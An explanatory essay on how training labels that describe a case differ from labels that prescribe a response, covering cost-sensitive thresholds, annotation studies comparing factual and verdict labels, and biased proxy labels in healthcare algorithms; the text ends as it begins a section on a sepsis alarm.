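# Training labels that say what a thing is and labels that say what to do about it

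## What a training label can record

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples. Someone collects many cases, attaches to each the answer the program should give, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers come close to the attached ones. The finished program is a model, and each attached answer is a label. A hospital might pair scans with the names of diseases, or an email company might pair messages with "spam" and "not spam". The model then predicts the answers for unlabelled scans or messages.

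In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each step. The reward function computes this number from the state of the environment or the agent's actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The reward only grades what the agent did and doesn't supply the right answer as a label would, so the agent has to find out by trial what would have earned a better grade.

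A single training case can have more than one correct label. Suppose a city wants a model to look at pictures from street cameras, and one picture shows a car beside a fire hydrant. An annotator, a person who attaches labels, could write "car within three metres of a hydrant". This is a property label, which records what a case is or what happened to it, whatever anyone then does about it. The annotator could instead write "tow", an action label, which records the response the case should get or did get. Or the annotator could write "illegally parked", which is a verdict, a judgement that someone did or did not break a rule. This verdict is close to an action label because a fine or a tow truck normally follows.

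A vehicle pictured within three metres of a hydrant might be labelled "illegally parked" or "tow". If a snowstorm has tied up every tow truck, "tow" may be wrong. If the vehicle is a delivery van and the city has exempted delivery vans, "tow" may again be wrong, and so is "illegally parked". Costs, rules, goals and available actions make up the decision context. The two kinds of label can be told apart by holding the case fixed, varying the context, and checking whether the right label changes. The training method in *EVOKE* (2026) deliberately varies the goal. For each state that an agent has reached, it keeps the original goal and adds others achievable from the same point, without changing the state, the visible history or the list of possible actions. It then carries out candidate actions, and an annotator who has seen the results marks the ones that advanced the goal. A step that is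 right under one goal can be wrong under another, so the label depends on both the state and the goal.

A label's wording doesn't reliably show whether it says what a thing is or what to do about it. The model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) labels text YES, NO or TBD. YES means that the text gives enough support for going ahead, NO that it gives enough support for refusing, and TBD that it supports neither, even though the three labels look like answers to a factual question. The text's tone doesn't determine the label, so a gloomy sentence can be labelled YES.

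A label can also be inaccurate for a reason unrelated to this distinction, because it records a different property from the one wanted. *Datasets*, a page of Google's machine learning course, describes a shop that wants to send helmet coupons to people who own bicycles but knows only who recently bought one. The shop can use "recently bought a bicycle" as a proxy label for ownership, but the label will be wrong if the bicycle was a present. Ownership and purchase are both properties of the customer, while sending the coupon is the action.

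### Three sources of action labels

An annotator can say what should be done. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) gave one group of annotators a rule, such as a dress code, and asked whether each picture broke it. These answers draw on the annotator's own sense of what the rule is for and how much leeway it allows, which nobody has to write down.

A log can record what was done. Banks keep their past loan decisions and courts their past rulings, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that some automated decision systems have learned from historical decisions that nobody collected for training. Such labels are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. They also reflect the circumstances in which they were made, such as a shortage of beds that month or an official's prejudice, and the log seldom shows what would have happened if the decision had gone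 the other way.

In the third case, a computer works out the best action from stated costs and a model of the situation, which still requires a definition of "best". *Gather or Act?* (2026) deals with incidents in computer-controlled physical systems, where a responder must either collect more information or intervene before a deadline. It compares labels that name the best action given the evidence at the time with labels that name the best action in hindsight. Models are scored by regret, which is how much worse the chosen decision was than the best one possible. Regret usually judges "best" with full knowledge, but the main comparison here uses the evidence at the time. On a stress test of 1,200 decisions, a model trained on the first kind of label had 11% less regret than the same model trained on hindsight labels. When both models were scored by hindsight, the estimated gap was almost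 unchanged, but its uncertainty interval just included zero. The choice of labels mattered less on ordinary incidents, because fewer decisions had high stakes (116 of 784, against 391 of 1,200 in the stress test).

### From a property to an action

All three sources fit one formula:

action = d(property, context)

Here d is the decision rule, the function that takes a property (or its probability) and a decision context and returns an action. Someone who has stored the property can apply d again whenever the context changes. They cannot do this if they stored only the action, because they have the output of d without its input. If d returned the same action for two different kinds of case in the old context, the stored label cannot distinguish them.

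The simplest decision rule is a threshold. Take a yes-or-no property, say illness, and two possible actions, treat or leave alone. Treating a healthy person is a false alarm and costs C_false; leaving an ill person alone is a miss and costs C_miss. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the rule by comparing average costs. If p is the probability that the person is ill, treatment costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and leaving alone costs p × C_miss. Treating is at least as cheap when

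(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss

and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The derivation sets the loss for a correct decision to zero. If that loss isn't zero, subtracting it from the loss for a mistake gives the same rule.

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the rule is to act on whichever possibility is more probable. If one error is worse, it can be right to act on the less probable possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stresses this with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely honest. In the example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because the customer is annoyed. It loses the whole sum if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the sum if it approves an honest one. The bank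 should then refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, but a $100 payment only once it passes about 15.5%. At a 5% probability of fraud, it should refuse the $1,000 payment and approve the $100 one.

In an invented example, a clinic sees four groups of 1,000 people, with illness risks of 2%, 8%, 20% and 60%. At first a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, so the threshold for treatment is 1/10. Later the treatment becomes scarcer and the illness easier to catch at a second visit, so the losses change to 3 and 7 and the threshold rises to 3/10. The table gives the total loss from each choice for each group.

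| Risk | Treat, costs 1 and 9 | Leave, costs 1 and 9 | Treat, costs 3 and 7 | Leave, costs 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 180 | 2,940 | 140 |
| 8% | 920 | 720 | 2,760 | 560 |
| 20% | 800 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 60% | 400 | 5,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |

Under the first set of costs, the clinic should treat the two riskier groups, for a total cost of 2,100. A model that has learned the four probabilities and a model that has learned only the labels "treat" and "do not treat" both select those groups, so no test at this stage could distinguish the two models.

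Then the costs change. The first model compares its probabilities with the new threshold and treats only the 60% group, for a total cost of 140 + 560 + 1,400 + 1,200 = 3,300. The second model has a single class for the 20% and 60% groups, so it must treat both or neither. Treating both costs 4,300, and treating no one costs 6,300. The class as a whole has a 40% risk, which is above the new threshold, so treating both is the better option. The extra 1,000 compared with the first model comes entirely from the 20% group, whose members still get a treatment they would now, on average, be better off without.

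The damage depends on where the threshold moves. Costs of 3 and 17 would have put it at 15%, still between 8% and 20%, and the second model would have lost nothing. The example also puts action labels at a disadvantage by assuming that they are perfectly uniform. If several doctors had labelled each patient and disagreed more often about the 20% group, the share of "treat" votes would have preserved part of the difference between the groups.

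Property labels also don't guarantee that a model will give usable probabilities. A model trained on "ill" and "healthy" that reports only the likelier of the two would call only the 60% group ill. Under the first costs, the clinic would pay 3,100, which is 1,000 more than it needs to. Ling and Sheng note that some standard learning algorithms are designed to predict the right class and estimate probabilities badly. They also describe MetaCost, a method that turns property labels into action labels. It estimates a probability for each training example, relabels the example according to the threshold, which builds the costs into the label, and trains a fresh model on the new labels.

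### Bleggs, shopping lists and the hen's call

*Disguised Queries*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, illustrates how one word can hide several questions. A new factory worker has to sort blue, furred, egg-shaped objects, called bleggs, from smooth red cubes, called rubes. A purple egg turns up, and the worker wonders what makes it a blegg. The worker then learns that the factory wants the metal inside the objects. Bleggs nearly always contain vanadium and rubes nearly always contain palladium, but about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium. These belong in the rube bin, but they still glow faintly in the dark, as almost all bleggs do and almost no rubes do.

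Yudkowsky argues that asking whether an object is a blegg stands in for different queries on different occasions. Choosing a bin for the object depends on its metal, while guessing whether it glows depends on its surface. The factory's scanner reports which bin an object should go in, so its output is an action label. If the factory later wanted to collect objects that glow, the bin records would misplace the 2% whose metal doesn't match their surface, while a record of shape, fur and metal would serve both purposes. Yudkowsky adds that without some query behind the question, nobody would have a reason to care about the answer. This suggests that property labels aren't neutral, since somebody chose to record fur with some use in mind.

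In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark about a grocery list, which can be descriptive or directive depending on how it is used. As an inventory, the list describes what is in the bag, and if the two don't match, the list is wrong. As a shopping list, it directs what should go in the bag, and a mismatch means the bag's contents are wrong. A hospital log can also be used both ways. The entry "treated" is descriptive when a clerk writes it, but it becomes directive when an engineer makes it the target for a model that will choose treatments.

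Millikan proposes that some representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. It leads directly to movement, without the chicks having to form a belief, consult a desire and draw a conclusion. Millikan thinks such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, because a pure description is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with a goal by inference. In the terms used here, an action label is the result of applying a decision rule, which a property label still needs before it can guide anything. Millikan extends the idea, more tentatively, to words like "rude", which both describe conduct and call for an attitude towards it. Labels such as "toxic comment" seem similar, and an annotator may well be unsure whether to judge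 what the comment is like or what attitude it calls for.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's, on which content depends on biological function, imply that every representation both describes and directs. If so, Millikan's category doesn't distinguish the hen's call from any other representation. This objection applies less to training labels, because changing the context and seeing whether the label changes doesn't rely on any theory of content.

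### The case for each kind of label

The classic argument for going straight to the decision comes from statistics. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) advises anyone with limited data to "avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". In his example, two classes of cases each follow a bell-shaped distribution in n measurements. Estimating both distributions in full and then deriving the boundary between them gives a formula with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, while a straight boundary needs only about n. With 256 measurements, that is 33,152 coefficients compared with about 256, and estimating the larger set well can take an unpredictably large number of observations. Similarly, under the first set of costs in the clinic, a model only has to separate the 8% group from the 20% group, and any data used to tell 2% from 8% changes no decision.

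Vapnik's argument, though, is against estimating whole distributions. It is weaker against a model that goes directly from a patient's measurements to a probability of illness, because such a model skips most of that work. Vapnik also grants that someone who knows the distributions can use them to solve various problems, and this kind of reuse is the main attraction of property labels. A clinic that has probabilities can send doubtful cases to a specialist or add evidence from a second model.

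A predicted risk can also be adjusted for a new population. Elkan proves a formula for this, assuming that ill people have the same pattern of findings in both places, and so do healthy people. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk in a town where 10% of patients are ill, the same findings mean a risk of about 49% in a town where 30% are ill. Elkan therefore advises training on the data as they stand and computing decisions afterwards. However, a forecast meant to serve many later decisions has to be accurate at more than one threshold, and a property label can be too coarse for the next decision.

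Computing decisions afterwards also requires someone to write down the costs, and people make mistakes in doing so. Elkan finds an error in the cost table published with a widely used set of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing an applicant who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid. The two entries should be equal, because refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged in both cases. The error comes from counting a missed profit as a cost in one cell and ignoring the baseline in the others. A loan officer who only marks applications "refuse" or "grant" never has to fill in such a table. The officer's implicit costs may be just as muddled, but nobody can check them for mistakes because they aren't written down.

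## Asking annotators for facts or for a verdict

Storing properties and computing the response later only helps if the computed response is the one people would have given. The two can differ even when the rule is simple. If a dress code bans short skirts, for example, asking whether a picture shows a short skirt should logically identify the same violations as asking whether it breaks the code. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four invented codes and found more violations when they applied the codes to people's factual reports than when people judged the violations themselves.

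### Skirts, fried food and large dogs

Each code lists three features, and an object breaks the code if it has any one of them. The researchers chose features that people could judge without expert knowledge or guessing anyone's intentions, although several are vague. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people in each condition judge each one. They recruited the 3,373 participants from the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code.

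In the factual condition, participants said yes or no to each of the three features without being told about the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to each person's answers, so a single yes made that person's label "violation". In the verdict condition, participants read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Average excess of violations in the factual condition |
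|---|---|---|
| Clothing | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| Comments | negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |
| Meals | high sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |

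The last column compares the percentage of participants whose answers amount to "violation". Balagopalan and colleagues also give the size of the gap regardless of direction, which is about 10 points for clothing and comments and up to 20 for meals and dogs. A 10-point gap is weak evidence on its own. If a fifth of a crowd would call some object a violation, two random groups of 20 from that crowd will differ by about 10 points on it by chance. Chance differences wouldn't consistently lean one way across 2,000 objects, so the consistent direction is better evidence of a real difference.

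The researchers also tested each object separately at the 5% significance level. The share of objects whose labels differed significantly between the two conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Up to 5% of objects could show a significant difference by chance even if the conditions were identical, so the result for comments doesn't show that any particular comment would be labeled differently. The result for meals is far beyond chance, and it rises to 63% for contentious meals, those on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. The researchers picked objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem would arise in a real school or apartment building.

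The verdict group's labels may have differed because that group had more information. Skin exposure that seems high for an office may seem ordinary for a night out, and only the verdict group knew that the clothes were for an office or school. So the researchers ran a third condition, which asked the factual questions but also gave the context, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". The labels still differed from the verdicts in all four settings. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the original factual labels. For comments, the added context widened the gap with the verdicts, and the share of comments with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%.

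### Models trained on each set

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for pictures and ALBERT for text. Each model learned to predict the violation label and the three features together. The researchers held out about 30% of the objects from training and had the models predict people's verdicts on those objects.

The models trained on facts were less accurate in all four settings and more often classified a permitted object as a violation. For comments, the loss of accuracy was not significant for some models under one of the two tests. On average, switching from verdicts to facts reduced accuracy as much as adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. On the comments, switching ALBERT from factual labels to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with the larger model BERT and keeping the factual labels improved accuracy by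 2.12%.

These figures are dated, because both networks are small and old by the standards of 2026 and a company can now give a language model the written rule when the model judges a case. The difference between the two sets of human answers doesn't depend on the networks, though, so it still affects anyone who uses such answers to train or test a newer model.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap may be arithmetic. Suppose an object has none of the three features and a participant wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one false report is

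1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

A participant who answers a single question about the violation, with the same 5% error rate, makes a false accusation only 5% of the time. The two groups differ by 9 points even though they see and think alike. Missed violations don't offset this difference. If an object has exactly one of the features, the factual route misses the violation only when the participant overlooks that feature and reports neither of the others, which happens 4.5% of the time.

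The inflation would be smaller if the same careless people made most of the errors. The researchers applied the rule to each person's answers separately. If they had instead taken the majority answer of all 20 people on each feature and then applied the rule, the inflation would have almost disappeared, because a random 5% error hardly ever wins a majority. None of the four codes requires all three features for a violation. With such a code, errors would tend to produce too few violations, so testing one would help separate the effect of this arithmetic from any psychological effect.

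Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the verdict condition also reported 11 of the 12 single features less often, and a single feature isn't joined to anything with "or". This is the best evidence that the question itself changed what people reported, but it isn't independent of the verdicts. Participants marked the features as reasons just after giving the verdict, and someone who has said that a dog is allowed would look inconsistent calling it large. In a check on part of the data, asking about the features before the verdict made no significant difference to the verdicts, but those participants also knew the rule.

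The number and arrangement of the questions also differed between conditions, which can shift labels even when the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using the same definitions but five different screen layouts. Across layouts, the share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and that of offensive language labels from 51.6% to 59.0%. Those differences are about as large as the gaps for clothing and comments. But models trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on test labels from the others, whereas matching the training labels to the test labels did help with verdicts. Layout could therefore account for some of the smaller gaps, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gaps for meals and dogs.

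Language models now do much of this labelling, and they may not react as people do. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs. The definitions stayed fixed, yet the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by about 6 points but raised the models' rate by about 2.7 points. The experiment didn't compare asking for facts with asking for verdicts, and measurements on people won't settle whether language models show the same leniency.

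Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh a wrong verdict differently from a wrong factual answer, because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold formula raises the probability needed to answer yes from 50% to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If two annotators both think a dog is 60% likely to count as large, the one asked for a fact will then call it large, and the one asked for a verdict will allow it. On this reading, a verdict already includes a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be, but nobody has recorded that judgment.

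This is the researchers' interpretation, and Balagopalan says in MIT News' *Study* that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". It fits the pattern across settings only loosely. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs and smallest for people's clothes and comments, where an annotator who gives a wrong verdict accuses someone most directly. The gaps for meals and dogs may have been larger just because the features in those codes were vaguer.

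There is independent evidence that blame can change a verdict while the facts stay the same. In an experiment in Turri and Blouw's *Excuse Validation*, a driver called Doreen does 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because her speedometer is faulty. Participants' answers counted only if they confirmed both speeds. Across this and four similar stories, 92% said that the person shouldn't be criticised, and only half agreed that the conduct was in any sense incorrect. In a second experiment, 56% said that the rules were broken when asked directly.

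But when Turri and Blouw described a chess player who took too long over a move, without the details that had made the earlier players blameless, 95–100% of participants in each version said that he broke the rules. So people evidently don't avoid every accusation. If the same tendency affected judgments about the dogs and the meals, it probably did so only because those cases were borderline.

### Which answer is right

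Doreen was speeding, and anyone who denies it is mistaken, so in her case the facts and an if-then rule give the better answer. In other cases, people have a good reason to depart from a rule's wording. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes a restaurant that bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb the customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose, and a naughty pet monkey does the reverse. Across four rules of this kind, the judgements of 115 people and of the language models depended on both text and purpose, so a record of whether a dog was present isn't enough to reproduce them.

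Annotators in the four-code experiment may have been lenient partly because they considered each code's purpose. An annotator may notice a small logo on a shirt and see no reason why an office would mind. The context condition doesn't rule this out, since telling people what a code is for isn't the same as asking them to weigh that purpose. Considering purpose can also make a verdict harsher, as with the monkey, so it would produce a one-sided gap only if most borderline cases happened to be harmless.

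Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts and then apply logic, or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that juries usually don't report factual findings before they say "guilty" or "not guilty", and that the US Supreme Court votes on the outcome before a justice writes the reasons. In their own work they treat the verdict as the target, because the systems they have in mind are meant to reproduce human judgement.

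The test labels were verdicts, so the models trained on verdicts were graded on the kind of answer they had learned to give. If the test labels had come from the factual condition, the same models would presumably have looked too lenient. The results show that factual labels are a poor substitute when verdicts are wanted, but they don't show that the verdicts were correct.

No experiment changed the rule after training, so the study doesn't test the main advantage claimed for factual labels. If the landlord stopped caring about grooming, the factual labels would still be usable, although applying the new rule to them would probably produce more violations than people would find if they judged violations directly. A "violation" label alone would be harder to reuse because it doesn't show whether the dog was large or just poorly groomed. Participants who gave verdicts in this study also marked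 their reasons, which would help, but they did so with the old rule in mind.

Training a model on plentiful factual labels and then adjusting it with a small number of verdicts may be cheaper than collecting every verdict afresh. MIT News reports that the team wanted to try this and also hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

### Personal views and written guidelines

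Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, also use the term "descriptive", but for a different distinction. In their descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey of beliefs. In their prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief set out in the dataset makers' guidelines. Studying what different groups find hateful requires annotators' own views, but an engineer enforcing one company's written rules needs labels that follow them.

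An invented example shows how the two distinctions cross.

| | The annotator's own standard | One written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Does this dog seem large to you? | Does this dog weigh more than 20 kg? |
| Verdict | Does this dog break the rule against large dogs? | Does this dog break the rule against dogs over 20 kg? |

Röttger and colleagues compare the columns, while Balagopalan and colleagues compare the rows, mostly on the left-hand side because their codes leave "large" and "high" undefined. Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms as descriptive because, they say, both ask for assessments of subjective facts. The boundary between the rows isn't sharp, since asking whether a post meets the criteria in a set of guidelines comes close to asking whether it breaks a rule.

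Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Annotators who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached 0.20. Those who were given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech reached 0.78. A control group that answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition reached 0.15.

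The impersonal question therefore did not increase agreement without the guidelines. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the group that gave personal views, which suggests that people fall back on their own opinions when a definition doesn't settle a case. High agreement doesn't make the labels right, since 20 people can apply a bad definition consistently. The low agreement in the personal group also isn't a fault if the aim is to find out what people think.

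If detailed guidelines make factual answers less noisy, they should also reduce the inflation that comes from joining three answers with "or". A dog code that sets a weight limit might show a much smaller gap than one that uses the word "large". Balagopalan and colleagues call for controlled experiments on how subjective the features are, and these would test the prediction.

A post labelled "hate speech" under one version of a company's guidelines may not count under the next, so the label depends on the guidelines as well as the post. Separate answers from many individuals are easier to reuse, because a researcher can group them differently or set a different threshold, but they are expensive to collect in useful numbers. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that recruited 641 annotators and covered just 15 examples.

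### Splitting a verdict into smaller questions

Several of the following studies, all from 2026, test parts of the reasoning behind the four-code experiment, though none repeats it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, annotators judged whether AI agents had complied with a written policy. Raw agreement between annotators stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, and no automatic evaluator scored better than always answering "compliant". The human labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The researchers recommend turning each clause of the policy into a condition that a program can check against the event log, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation.

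That is nearly the opposite of what Balagopalan and colleagues advise, though the two approaches may suit different rules. Whether an agent checked a booking number before it paid a refund can be checked in a log, but there is no definite answer to whether a dog looks aggressive, even if the question is broken into smaller ones.

A single verdict can also hide two different judgements. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which language models label everyday behaviour acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. To answer, a model has to judge whether a given cultural norm applies and whether the behaviour conforms to it. When the models were given only the name of a country, and not the norm, their judgement of whether the norm applied fell to near chance while their judgement of conformity stayed well above it, a difference the combined score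 concealed. Asking the two questions separately separated the two judgements for the most advanced models but not for small open ones.

The evidence that smaller questions give better labels is limited and mixed. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) replaced disputed labels for court rulings and parliamentary evidence with factual questions, and derived the labels mechanically from the answers. After a third reader resolved disagreements, the results matched the study's automatic labels on 8 of 10 rulings and 12 of 12 pieces of evidence, but the sample is too small to show much. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested language models on labeling how well a reference text supports an answer, comparing part-by-part checks with a single overall label. On partly supported answers in one dataset, the overall label was more accurate by 14.5 to 33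 points, depending on the model. On another dataset, checking the parts was at least as accurate for every model. Both datasets concern factual support and involve no accusations against anyone.

People in different countries may also respond differently to the form of a question. In the human study from *Whose Norms?* (2026), asking for a personal choice instead of a judgement about the norm changed the answers modestly overall, but the effect varied by country, with the largest contrast between Brazil and South Africa. All the participants in the four-code experiment came from two neighbouring countries, so the gap it found may not be the same size elsewhere.

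### People's choices and correct categories

Balagopalan and colleagues could not say which of their labels were correct. Photographs of ordinary objects have a correct answer, which researchers can compare with what people chose. Hou (2026) made this comparison in *HumanDec*, using degraded pictures in 16 categories. If an observer calls a blurred bear a dog, "bear" describes what the picture shows and "dog" records the observer's response. Neither label is a verdict or an instruction, so the study is only indirectly relevant to rules, but it tests whether training on human answers is the best way to predict them.

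Hou trained four models, each with three or four billion parameters, on either the correct category for each picture or the spread of categories that people had chosen for it. The training pictures came from a collection with 84,523 human responses. Hou held back one type of picture at a time (blurred, noisy or sketched) for testing and repeated each run three times, which gave 36 comparisons. The main score measured how much probability a model gave to the answers people chose.

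Within the original collection, models trained on people's choices predicted people's responses better than models trained on correct categories in 31 of 36 comparisons, and the other 5 were too close to call. Hou then used the same models to predict responses from a separate experiment with different observers, pictures and procedure. There, the models trained on correct categories predicted better in 29 comparisons, and the other 7 were too close to call.

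The models trained on human choices kept one advantage in the new experiment. When an observer made a mistake, these models picked the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than the models trained on correct categories. They had evidently learned something about human errors that carried over, but their overall probabilities fit the original experiment better than the new one.

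The advice to train on the kind of answer one wants to predict held in the setting where Hou collected the training labels, but mostly failed in the next setting. The pictures, people and procedure all changed together, so the study can't show which change caused the failure. Also, two of the three original test sets had only two to four responses per picture.

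## Treatment and spending as stand-ins for illness

Hospitals and insurers record payments and orders for drugs and tests. These records of past decisions can serve as labels, but they depend on more than how ill the patient was. Researchers have documented the effects of using such labels in one algorithm that predicts spending and another that predicts sepsis.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used algorithm. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next.

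Cost is an imperfect substitute for need because it also depends on whether people get care. Sick people usually use more care, but they first have to notice that something is wrong, get to a clinic, take time off work and pay any share of the bill. The doctor has to take the complaint seriously and order tests or treatment, and the patient has to trust the doctor enough to accept them. Poverty, distance and discrimination can all interfere with these steps. If they do so more often for one group, its members will cost less than other people who are just as ill.

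Suppose people in group A receive 90% of the care they need and people in group B receive 60%. A patient who needs $10,000 of care will cost $9,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B. If the programme admits people with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, it will admit only the patient in group A, even if the model predicts both costs perfectly. Someone in group B has to need about $13,300 of care to reach the cutoff, 50% more than the roughly $8,900 required in group A. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much, because low spending in one year already predicts low spending in the next.

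Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and compared patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with equal scores should have been equally ill. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. But Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have about the same costs. The algorithm predicted costs, as it was designed to, so an audit that checked only those predictions would have found little wrong.

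A count of chronic conditions is imperfect because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. People who rarely see a doctor will have too few diagnoses, so the true gap may have been larger. Direct measurements also showed that Black patients were in worse health at equal scores, with problems such as worse blood pressure and worse control of diabetes.

The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the ranking departed from illness. A better label wouldn't raise the share as much, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of chronic conditions, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models, Black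 patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions.

### Checking a label on a small sample

That audit required detailed records on almost 50,000 people. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a check called AEquity that needs far fewer. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and reconstructs it. The researchers train the network on more and more patients from one group, plot how the reconstruction error changes, and use the shape of the curve to estimate how many examples the network needs. If a label picks out similar patients in two groups, the estimates for those groups should be close.

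The test of AEquity used health-cost data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, balanced by race. Among patients at high predicted risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 39% more examples than the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was indistinguishable from zero (the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16). The results therefore favoured chronic conditions as the label, as the full audit did.

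The method can only choose among labels already in the data. It might pass a label that misses half of all illness in both groups, and it could fail a good label if the sickest people in the two groups have different diseases. The distortion in the cost data was already known, so the result doesn't show how often AEquity would find a distorted label that nobody had suspected.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

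Leaving race out of the inputs didn't remove the bias, but leaving out other information can sometimes help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that adding an input can improve predictions of a proxy label while worsening predictions of the outcome it stands for. Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime, but the reasoning also applies to spending.

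Suppose two patients cost the same last year, but one lives beside a hospital and the other lives two hours away. If distance discourages visits but has no effect on health, the remote patient was probably more ill, because someone who lives that far away has to be sicker to incur the same costs. The remote patient will still probably cost less next year, because part of last year's spending was due to chance, and costs tend to move back towards the average for people who live that far away, which is lower. So among patients with the same past spending, greater distance predicts lower future costs but more illness.

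Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of adding an input like this to a model that predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. If error means the average squared difference between the prediction and the true quantity, then

error with the input − error without it = V − 2C

V is how much the input makes the predictions vary among patients who are otherwise alike, and it can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and true illness among those patients, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. In the example, predictions and illness move in opposite directions, so C is negative and adding distance must increase the error. Adding an input also increases the error if C is positive but less than half of V.

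Calculating C requires a record of true illness, which the engineers lack, so they have to rely on a theory of how the records came about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same problem with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. They had to simulate who went on to commit crimes, because official records leave out unreported crimes. They also prove that extra information generally helps if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error. The warning therefore applies to systematic distortions, such as unequal access to care.

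### A sepsis alarm that follows the doctor

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so hospitals want a warning. Epic, whose medical-records software serves about half of US patients, built a sepsis alarm into that software.

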